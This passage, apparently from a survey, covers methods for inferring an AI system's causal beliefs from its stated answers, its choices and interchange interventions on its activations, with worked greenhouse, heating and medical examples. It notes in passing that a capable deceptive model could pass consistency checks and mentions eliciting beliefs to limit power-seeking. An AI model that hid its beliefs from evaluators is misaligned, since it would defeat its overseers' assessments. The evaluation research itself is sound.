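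### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

A model might give a sensible answer that has nothing to do with how it acts. Yamin and colleagues tested for this on four medical tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children), with 200 cases each and five repetitions. For each case the model gave the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, two things should hold:

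- **Sufficiency.** Once we know the stated probability, the choice should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is really ill.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

For monotonicity, the researchers check whether *any* fixed set of preferences would fit the choices.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations and was clearly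 violated in only one, Llama-4 Scout on fever.

If the model passed both tests, its choices would look like those of someone who holds the belief it states. That wouldn't prove that the model holds the belief, because a capable enough deceiver could also pass.

Failing the sufficiency test doesn't always mean that the stated belief is wrong, either, because the researchers chose the variable. Suppose a model honestly gives each patient in a group a 40% chance of heart disease. Half the patients show signs of a severe form, and 60% of that half are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The model diagnoses the first half, because missing a severe case would be worse, and defers on the others. Its choices give information about who is ill beyond the stated 40%, so it fails the test. The model reported its belief about "heart disease, yes or no" correctly, but its choices depend on a finer variable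 that the researchers didn't ask about.

An evaluator could instead test a causal belief, such as one about the blood pressure drug. They could ask the system what the pressure would be under do(D = 1) and do(D = 0), ask in another conversation whether to prescribe the drug, and compare both replies with results from a randomised trial. Inferring a causal model from decisions alone is harder.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

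No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to change the grain or definition of the causal variables while keeping the situation fixed. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) comes close. It pairs prompts that have the same evidence but different targets, such as whether similar past trends in sixth-grade mathematics support a conclusion about sixth grade or about ninth grade. But moving to ninth grade changes what the conclusion is about, rather than how the same thing is described. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models filled in the steps between a cause and an effect, then confirmed most of the steps as causal. This makes the description finer, but the study does not compare it with a coarse one.

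Yamin and colleagues compared coarse and fine answers, though about diagnoses, not effects. If we divide patients by some attribute, the probability of disease for the whole group should equal the weighted average of the subgroups' probabilities. The models' answers typically departed from this equality by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true rates.

An evaluator could run a simple version of the missing experiment with the heated building. The evaluator would describe the building in ordinary words, say that the heater stays at one setting and the room is at 20 degrees when it is 5 outside, and ask what happens if the outdoor temperature drops to −5. Only the variable in the question would change from one version to the next. If the model expects the room to cool to 10 degrees, it should give the following answers.

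| Variable in the question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| Indoor temperature | falls from 20 to 10 |
| Gap between indoors and outdoors | stays at 15 |
| Whether the room is below 12 degrees | changes from no to yes |
| Whether the room is below freezing | stays at no |

The evaluator needs to know how to translate between the variables, but not the right answer. A model that predicts 12 degrees indoors should give the gap as 17.

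Each question needs a new conversation because a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, an effect that *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies. The evaluator should also reword each question without changing its variable, to measure how much the answers vary when the variable stays the same. If answers about the temperature and answers about the gap are consistent less often than answers to two wordings of the same question, then the choice of variable itself affects the answers.

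Some versions could add a variable. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) shows that adding grey hair and glasses as variables between a person's age and an image classifier's prediction changes how the influence of age is divided, but not its total. Similarly, mentioning the temperature of the walls may change whether the outdoor temperature has a *direct* effect on the room, but it shouldn't change how cold the model predicts the room will get. Another version could use total cholesterol as the variable. A good answer would be that the effect depends on whether LDL or HDL rises.

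### Why did the answer change?

Suppose a model says that a 10-degree drop in outdoor temperature will lower the indoor temperature by 10 degrees. In a new conversation, it says that the same drop won't change the difference between the two temperatures. These answers express the same belief using different variables, so each can be derived from the other.

Now suppose the model answers that the gap will *grow* by 10 degrees. This doesn't fit with a 10-degree drop indoors, but the model may have misunderstood the question. If it took "gap" to mean the difference between the room and a thermostat set to 20, its answer is correct. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports a similar misreading. Models given little context took "virus" in the biological sense when the researchers meant computer viruses, and the larger models corrected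 themselves when given more context. The evaluator can define the gap, ask the model to restate the question, and see whether its answers become consistent.

If the answer still switches between "stays the same" and "grows" after that, the model probably has no stable belief about the gap. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested small, older models, and most gave nearly unrelated probabilities for paraphrases of the same sentence. Newer models can be much steadier. When Yamin and colleagues reframed their probability question, answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved about as much as they did when the question was repeated unchanged, while Llama-4 Scout's moved considerably more.

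A mixture of "yes" and "no" answers isn't enough to show instability, though. A model that always assigns a 50% chance to the pipes freezing may answer "yes" half the time, so the evaluator should ask for the probability as well.

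## What can be inferred from a system's decisions?

An evaluator can also study a system's decisions, which may reveal beliefs that the system can't or won't report. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result about honest answers is another reason not to rely on questions alone.

The central theoretical result is from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that if an agent keeps choosing well after a large enough set of interventions on its environment, we can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its choices. An agent here is anything that picks actions to earn a high payoff, including an image classifier. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the result intuitively. An agent can keep its payoff high across all these interventions only if its choices take account of whatever affects the payoff,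 whatever affects those things, and so on.

### How a choice reveals a belief

Suppose an AI manages a greenhouse and has to guess, for each pot, whether a seedling will come up. It scores one point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. An evaluator wants to know whether the AI believes that compost helps seeds sprout. Let X be 0 if the pot contains compost and 1 if plain soil. Let Y be 0 if a seedling comes up and 1 if none does.

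The evaluator shows the AI a pot and explains how they prepared it. With probability q, they filled it with compost, which is do(X = 0). Otherwise they took the seed out, which is do(Y = 1). Write p for the probability, according to the AI, that a seed in compost will sprout. On average, the guess "seedling" then earns qp points and the guess "no seedling" earns 1 − qp. The two guesses are equally good when qp = 0.5, so as q rises, the AI should switch from "no seedling" to "seedling" at

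q = 0.5 / p

If the AI switches at q = 0.625, it takes p to be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The evaluator repeats the test with plain soil instead of compost, and the AI switches at q = 0.8, so it gives a seed in plain soil a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The two probabilities differ, so X affects Y in the AI's model.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying many random values of q. In the compost test, the AI should guess "no seedling" for about 625 out of 1,000 values between 0 and 1. If the AI thought that seeds in compost usually fail, it would guess "no seedling" at every q. The evaluator would then have to replace the emptied pots with pots that have a transplanted seedling.

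To recover a whole graph, the algorithm runs this kind of test on one variable after another. It changes one variable, holds all the others except the target fixed, and checks whether the target's probability changes. It starts with the direct causes of the payoff and works backwards.

The method can even reveal how an agent connects things nobody observes. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can see the diseases directly, but treatments can cure them. We could learn whether one disease causes the other by curing the first and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

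### What the evaluator must already know

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The evaluator knows the full list of variables, which must include every common cause of two variables on the list.
- The evaluator knows the payoff for every combination of choice and outcome.
- The agent's choice doesn't affect anything that in turn affects the payoff. Guessing that a seedling will come up doesn't make it grow.
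- No single way of choosing is best in every possible environment.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and chooses well after every local intervention and every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value or swapping "yes" and "no".

Even then, the theorem covers almost all environments, but not all. If a variable changes only how widely some quantity varies, and the payoff depends only on that quantity's average, the variable won't affect the agent's choices. The method also misses anything that has no effect on the payoff. For example, the greenhouse tests can't show whether the AI thinks a growing seedling dries out the soil.

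The first assumption matters most for variable choice, because the evaluator can't learn from the algorithm's output that the list of variables is wrong. Richens and Everitt also note that interventions don't naturally represent some shifts, such as a change in the set of variables. If a heating controller chooses well after any fully specified change, Ana and Ben could in principle each apply the procedure to it and recover their own graph. The theorem shows that the controller's choices contain enough information to recover both graphs, but not that the controller uses either person's variables.

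### When one value covers two states

Now suppose the greenhouse has two kinds of compost, leaf mould and manure. The AI expects 90% of seeds to sprout in leaf mould and 60% in manure. It has seen two bags of leaf mould for every bag of manure, so when the evaluator just says "compost", the AI expects (2 × 90% + 60%) / 3 = 80% of seeds to sprout.

| What the evaluator says is in the pot | AI's probability of a seedling | Switching point |
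|---|---|---|
| Plain soil | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Compost | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| Leaf mould | 0.9 | 0.556 |
| Manure | 0.6 | 0.833 |

The figure of 0.8 reflects the two-to-one mix, not a belief about either kind of compost. The AI expects manure to do slightly worse than plain soil. If the greenhouse ran out of leaf mould and the AI knew it, the AI would take "compost" to mean manure and switch at 0.833. The evaluator would conclude that the AI had come to believe that compost is harmful, although its beliefs about leaf mould and manure had not changed.

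Filling a pot with "compost" is an ambiguous intervention, like raising total cholesterol. Richens and Everitt's assumptions don't rule it out, because the kind of compost need not be a common cause of anything on the evaluator's list. Testing more values of q wouldn't help either, because an AI that treats all compost alike and expects 80% of seeds to sprout in it would also switch at 0.625. The evaluator can tell these two AIs apart only by naming the kind of compost, so they must already suspect that the kind matters.

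A mistake about the payoffs can also distort the inferred probabilities. Suppose training made the AI value a correct "seedling" at 1.5 points and a correct "no seedling" at 1 point. It will then switch when 1.5qp = 1 − qp, or qp = 0.4. An evaluator who assumes equal payoffs will read a switch at 0.625 as a probability of 0.8, when the AI's actual probability is 0.64. For plain soil, they will report 0.625 instead of 0.5. They will still correctly infer that the AI expects compost to help, because the two switching points differ, but both probabilities will be too high.

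### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents don't always choose perfectly, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of the theorem. It assumes a limit on the agent's regret, the average payoff it loses compared with the best possible choices.

Suppose the greenhouse AI may lose up to 0.1 points per pot. The average scores of its two guesses differ by 2qp − 1, so at the observed switching point qp could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. A switch at q = 0.625 means p is between 0.72 and 0.88 for compost, and a switch at q = 0.8 means it is between 0.56 and 0.69 for plain soil. These ranges don't overlap, so the evaluator can still draw the arrow. If the AI may lose up to 0.2 points, the ranges become 0.64 to 0.96 and 0.5 to 0.75, which overlap, so the evaluator should leave the arrow out.

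This cautious approach works in general. A graph drawn this way has no false arrows, though it may lack some weak true ones. When regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it.

Richens and Everitt tried a simple version of the algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, with an arrow in one direction or the other, and an agent choosing between two options. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the options. The algorithm still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but they gave the algorithm the same two variables they had used to build the environments, so they did not test what happens when the list of variables is wrong.

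Richens and Everitt assume that a robust agent's choices are nearly the best possible in reality, and conclude that the agent must have learned the *true* causal model. An evaluator interested in beliefs can apply the same reasoning to an agent that is mistaken about the world. Assuming the agent chooses well given what it expects, the result describes those expectations.

### One record of behaviour, two internal models

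An evaluator often can't test every intervention and has only a record of how a system behaved in one setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much can be inferred from such a record. It defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, such as "this treatment leads to recovery with probability 0.8". It also assumes the AI is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the results of its own decisions in the setting where it was trained.

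Its main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Let Z be a yes-or-no measure of blood pressure. Whichever treatment the AI chooses, Z is 1 in 40% of patients. Of the patients with Z = 1, half recover on treatment 0 and all recover on treatment 1. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. Which treatment will it prefer?

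The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1, so the record shows how they would do, but not how the other 60% would do if their Z were 1. The AI could therefore expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients to recover on treatment 1, and anywhere from 20% to 80% on treatment 0.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rates that fit the record, with Z fixed at 1 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |
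| First possible internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second possible internal model | 80% | 40% |

Both models predict exactly the behaviour and results in the record. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, while an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The evaluator can infer only that the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so they can't rule out either choice.

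The evaluator can narrow the range by collecting more relevant records. If Z had been 1 in 90% of the original patients, only 10% would be in doubt under each treatment. Records from several settings, in which experimenters had changed some of the variables, would also help. But if the AI learns only that *something* about blood pressure has changed, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

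Some beliefs that matter in an alignment assessment are even harder to infer, such as whether the AI thinks a treatment harms people who would have done better on the other one. Overall, 40% of the original patients recover on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. The AI may believe that everyone who recovers on treatment 0 would also recover on treatment 1, so that choosing treatment 1 harms nobody. Or it may believe that treatment 1 fails for exactly the 40% whom treatment 0 would have helped. It would behave the same way under either belief. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The paper proves that behaviour can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

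In one version of the example, the evaluator records a test result, but the AI has formed its own concept of disease progression and tries to improve that instead. If a good test result means good progress in the AI's sense at least 90% of the time, the advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 lies between −64 and +82 points. With no information about how the two variables are related, it could be anything from −100 to +100. An evaluator who suspects that the system has its own version of an outcome therefore needs evidence of how closely that version agrees with the recorded one.

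Otherwise, the AI's model and the evaluator's record share the same variables. The AI's model may include hidden influences on blood pressure and recovery, so the bounds hold even if the AI tracks features of patients that the evaluator never recorded. But the bounds depend on the second drug making no difference to patients whose Z was already 1. An AI might distinguish blood pressure that a drug controls from blood pressure that was never a problem. It could then expect different results even for the 40% whose results seemed safe to predict, and its expected advantage for treatment 1 could fall outside the calculated range.

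### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stay in one environment but can pursue many goals there. It describes the environment by a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The paper's algorithm recovers those probabilities from the agent's first action when it is given a choice between two goals.

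In a greenhouse version, the AI would sow 100 pots of the same kind. Its first action would commit it to aiming for either at most k seedlings or more than k. It should choose more than k when k is low and at most k when k is high. If it switches when k is about 80, it expects around 80% of the seeds to sprout.

Let P be the true probability of some change of state, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

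|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent, and at most 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. So an agent with a high failure rate can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that cares only about the very next step reveals nothing, because it can choose perfectly without having learned these probabilities.

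In a test of a simplified algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent always failed completely at some of them.

Richens and colleagues call their algorithm unsupervised because its only input is the agent's policy. But a policy is a rule that turns states and goals into actions, so someone has already decided what counts as a state. In the greenhouse, that person would have chosen whether a pot's state is "compost" or "leaf mould".

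The recovered model also leaves out some causal information. If each state records the temperature and the moisture of the soil at the same moment, the probabilities of moving between states generally can't show which one affects the other. An agent needs this knowledge to adapt when someone intervenes on the soil's moisture, but not to pursue new goals in an unchanged greenhouse. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

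They wanted to recover how the environment really works, not what the agent believes about it. But they point out that the proof also holds if we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The algorithm then returns that model, which is what an evaluator wants. In either case, the result shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

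The original proof required an agent that sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements, which brings the theory closer to real AI agents, since they rarely see everything and often choose partly at random. The result covers an agent that randomises only if it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible policy, and its choices give a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required. The set of states is still fixed before the analysis starts.

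### Agents that change their surroundings

If the greenhouse AI could water the pots as well as guess, its choices would affect whether seeds sprout, and Richens and Everitt's theorem would no longer apply. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including agents that make a series of decisions without seeing all of it. The paper also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

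The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* illustrates the problem with an AI that controls a lawn sprinkler. The AI knows what month it is, the month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The AI is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using water. In a separate example with the same payoffs as the greenhouse, the agent switches at 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7.

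The evaluator must know a lot before using the method. They need to know every variable and its type (decision, payoff or part of the environment), the payoff function, and how the agent's decision affects the things it acts on directly. In the sprinkler example, the last of these includes how rain and the sprinkler together determine whether the grass is wet, so the main thing left to discover is how likely rain is in each month.

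*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) proposes a research programme that builds on these proofs to establish which assumptions about the task, the agent and the user's prior knowledge let a user recover which causal models. One part concerns the causal beliefs of agents that perform imperfectly. For example, a user who wants to limit power-seeking might want to know which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate in pursuit of its goals.

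In an April 2026 AIhub interview, *Causal models for decision systems*, Ceriscioli said that this work does not yet have a scalable algorithm for practical use, and that the current algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose. The next step builds on *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), in which an agent tracks both the current state and which intervention may have changed its environment. Ceriscioli also remarked that the initial description of an environment may turn out to be inappropriate after deployment. The planning framework can represent a change in how the listed variables behave. If the description lacks a variable, the agent will probably need something more, because the framework's interventions act only on listed variables.

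### Subjective causality in economics

Economists and decision theorists have asked similar questions about people. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts with a person's preferences between interventions, such as a preference for a law that fixes rents over one that fixes wages. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, Halpern and Piermont can construct a causal model, a probability distribution over outside factors, and a utility for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. They also establish when only one causal model fits the preferences.

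This approach has an important advantage over Richens and Everitt's in that the evaluator doesn't need to know the utility function, because the analysis recovers it along with the causal model. But the evaluator still has to supply the variables, because the person can only rank interventions on things that someone has listed.

Ellis and Thysen, in *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), infer the relevant parts of a person's causal model from the actions that person chooses. They suggest using the method alongside surveys, to check whether people act on the model they describe. They also ask how an analyst could tell two people apart when one person's model contains more variables than the other's. This question is useful to an AI evaluator because decisions might show that a system ignores one of the evaluator's variables, such as the kind of compost, though finding a variable that the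 system uses and the evaluator has never thought of is a different problem.

People's causal judgements don't always fit a single model. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey, examines how far elicitation methods capture people's beliefs rather than artefacts of the measurement. In one method it describes, Ambuehl and Huang (2025) choose a set of variables and ask people for the probability of every outcome under every possible intervention. Even three yes-or-no variables allow 18 interventions that leave at least one variable free, so the answers can conflict in many ways. The survey concludes that causal graphs explain part of the variation in what people say but leave a substantial part unexplained. Some of the remainder may be inconsistency, and some could come from people who reason consistently with variables that the researchers left out.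 The greenhouse AI would similarly seem erratic to an evaluator who recorded only "compost" while the bags kept changing.

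## Can a system's own variables be found inside it?

The greenhouse evaluator saw only the AI's guesses, so they couldn't tell whether it distinguished leaf mould from manure unless they thought to name the two. An evaluator who can inspect and change the AI's internal activity can also propose a simple causal model of what the AI computes and check whether parts of its network play the roles of the variables in that model.

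### When does a simple model fit a detailed one?

The check relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defined an early version.

Suppose a detailed model of a house has two rooms. The upstairs room is always 18 degrees warmer than outdoors, and the downstairs room 12 degrees warmer. A simpler model has only the average indoor temperature, which is 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If we lower the outdoor temperature to −5 in the detailed model, the rooms settle at 13 and 7, and we can then average them to get 10. If we switch to the simple model first and lower the outdoor temperature there, we also get −5 + 15 = 10. Changing and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then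 changing:

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

Here i is an intervention on the detailed model, τ translates the detailed model's states into states of the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention the researcher wants to cover.

Total cholesterol fails this test, as Rubenstein and colleagues point out, because one intervention on the total can correspond to diets with opposite effects.

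Beckers and Halpern compared several stricter versions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). The strictest is constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the simple model has a separate group of variables in the detailed one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as particularly useful for AI models. In a neural network, the detailed variables are the neurons' activations, so one group of neurons might correspond to the outdoor temperature and another to the indoor temperature.

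### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers usually test such a correspondence with interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's activity from one run into another. A simplified version of a network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how they work.

The network sees two pairs of shapes. It answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. Write x₁ to x₄ for the shapes, with 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Four neurons compare them:

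a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

c = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

d = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The rest of the network answers "yes" if a + b equals c + d.

A researcher guesses that the network works out whether the first pair matches, works out whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. They also guess that neurons a and b together record the result for the first pair. The test has four steps:

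1. Run the network on a base input, say two squares followed by two circles. All four neurons are at 0, and the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair is a square and a circle. Now a = 1 and b = 0.
3. Run the base input again, but replace a and b with their values from the source. Now a + b = 1 and c + d = 0, so the network answers "no".
4. Make the same swap in the hypothesis. The first pair now counts as not matching and the second still matches, so the hypothesis also predicts "no".

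The network and the hypothesis agree in this case. The table compares the guess with two others, using the same base input.

| Guess | First pair in the source | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b record whether the first pair matches | square, circle | no | no |
| a and b record which shape comes first | circle, circle | no | yes |
| a alone records whether the first pair matches | circle, square | no | yes |

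The second guess fails because it implies that the swap turns the first square into a circle, so the pair no longer matches. The third guess fails here too, but it would have passed if the source had been a square and a circle. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the share of pairs on which the network and the hypothesis agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researcher had to supply the variables, the rule connecting them and the neurons to look at. The test can reject a guess, but it doesn't show which variable to try next.

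Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained on the same kind of task, in which researchers could not match the variables to groups of neurons. Suppose P = 1 if the first pair matches and Q = 1 if the second does, but a network stores them as u = P + Q and v = P − Q. No single neuron holds P, just as neither of Spirtes' mixtures was the position of a particle. To change P alone, a researcher has to work out P and Q from u and v, replace P with its value from the source run, and convert back. If the base has P = Q = 1 and the source has P = Q = 0, the new values are u = 1 and v = −1, neither of which appears in the source run.

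A method called distributed alignment search finds such conversions by starting with an arbitrary rotation of the activations and adjusting it until swaps give the answers that the hypothesis predicts. A rotation was enough to find the matching variables in the trained network.

### From the network's computation to its causal beliefs

The arrows in such a hypothesis describe how the network computes its answer, which may differ from its beliefs about what causes what. For example, the weather AI described earlier infers the wind speed partly from the gauge, so its computation runs from the gauge reading to the wind speed, even if the wind causes the reading in its model of the weather.

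To find a causal belief, an evaluator should swap neural activity while the AI answers questions about interventions. Suppose the heating controller is a neural network, and the evaluator asks it what the indoor temperature would be if an intervention set the outdoor temperature to 5 degrees. If a group of neurons stores the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature that Ben described, copying in its activity from a run where a stronger heater keeps the gap at 25 degrees should raise the prediction from 20 to 30 degrees. If the controller just looks up indoor temperatures in a table, the evaluator should find no such group.

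Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used swaps to find a less obvious variable in a large language model. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They guessed that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it comes first or second in the story, and finds the right label before retrieving the name of the drink.

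In one test, the correct answer to the base story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The correct answer to the source story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied activity from the last word position in the later layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the *base* story but the wrong answer to both questions. This is strong evidence that those layers hold something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. An evaluator who looked there only for the names of drinks would have missed the variable. Prakash and colleagues also built on earlier research that had described these order labels.

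### With a flexible enough map, almost any guess passes

A rotation is a simple kind of map between neurons and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every possible map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

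- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a complicated map can use a layer's activity to identify the input, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and produce activity that makes the network give that output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

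The diet AI's diets all change LDL and HDL in the same ratio, so a model with only total cholesterol and a model with LDL and HDL make the same predictions about every diet on its list. If the network meets the assumptions, each model passes perfectly under some map, so passing can't show which variables the AI uses.

The theorem guarantees that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. They used a small network that was more than 99% accurate on the task with two pairs, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. With rotations, hypotheses about matching pairs did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained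 network with random weights.

They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. The non-linear maps matched the same algorithm to all of them, and matched it perfectly to versions with random weights. The largest model started to get the task right about 3,000 steps into training, but the most complex map gave near-perfect scores from the start.

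These experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task at all. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a system's variables unless we know how flexible the map was. At a minimum, an evaluator should run the same search on a network with random weights and see how well it scores.

### Which maps should count?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues cite many studies that use linear maps to locate variables in language models, for tasks including arithmetic, sentiment and recalling facts. When they wrote, researchers had found non-linearly encoded variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but not in pretrained large language models. In Sutter and colleagues' sentence experiments, scores with linear maps also tracked the model's ability more closely than scores with non-linear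 maps.

Still, a linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes in some other way. It can also be too permissive, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case and say they can't formally justify the intuition in favour of linear maps.

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model solves the task in general. For the diet AI, an evaluator could fit maps for both cholesterol models using the listed diets, then test them on the new drug that raises only HDL. A map that has only memorised the diets will probably fail on the drug.

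Geiger and colleagues accept that under an unrestricted map the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network as if it ran that algorithm. But they reply that we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and for this the algorithm has to fit the way the system itself encodes information. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, if a model can judge whether a price lies between two numbers, we'd like to know whether it can still do so when the price is in Turkish lira.

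They also suggest that the suspicious maps are very hard to learn. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments with pairs, that held for only one of the three hypotheses, the one in which the network copies the first item. The other two were easy to match. The difficulty of learning a map therefore offers little protection against suspicious maps, and the argument from prediction is better.

### Is the system mistaken, or is it using another variable?

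Suppose a network nearly always behaves as if it checks whether two faces have the same expression, but treats one pair with different expressions as the same. We could say that it represents sameness of expression and is wrong about this pair, or that it represents a slightly different variable, "same expression, or this particular pair", and makes no mistake. The second description fits the swaps better.

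The labelling system that left the warning off wet cement may have misjudged a corrosive product, or it may have been correctly applying a narrower category, corrosive liquids. A search for the best-fitting variables will always favour descriptions in which the system is right about its own odd categories, so the evaluator may never find an error.

Geiger and colleagues think misrepresentation is possible only if a less accurate match is sometimes preferable. It might be preferable because a simpler algorithm predicts more new cases, or because the larger system treats the odd result as an error and corrects it. An evaluator could test the second possibility by showing the labelling system that wet cement burns skin. If it then adds warnings to other corrosive powders, that is some evidence that it had a general idea of corrosiveness and had applied it badly.

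### Learning from the cases that fail

A failed hypothesis can help identify the missing variable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs by whether swaps between them behave as the hypothesis predicts. They connect two inputs if swapping works in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. To test whether the groups reflect a real pattern, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

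They tried this on a small language model trained to compute "(A and B) or C" from three yes-or-no facts. They deliberately started with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer. At one place in the network, swaps agreed with this hypothesis about 78% of the time. The inputs split into a group where "A and B" was false and a group where it was true. In the first group the answer is just C, so activity that tracked only C could be mistaken for the answer. This showed that the hypothesis was missing the variable "A and B". Repeating the procedure separated A from B. It also indicated that the model didn't use "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

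In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten people filling containers and answered questions about them. The hypothesis was that the model finds a person by their position in the list. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last one, but failed for the six in the middle. Other researchers had already found this pattern by hand, so the experiment was a good check on the method.

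In the third experiment, Li and colleagues examined a supposed variable for the language spoken in a city in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers had used a method designed to isolate language from related facts such as the country, but swapping activations gave the predicted result only 14.3% of the time. Li and colleagues found that this rate rose to about 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, while cities with other languages formed a mixed group with a very low rate. The variable separated a few major languages but did not represent language in general.

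The method still needs a task and an initial hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested mostly hypotheses with one variable. Someone also has to notice what the inputs in a group have in common. This was easy in the logic experiment because the researchers already knew A, B and C.

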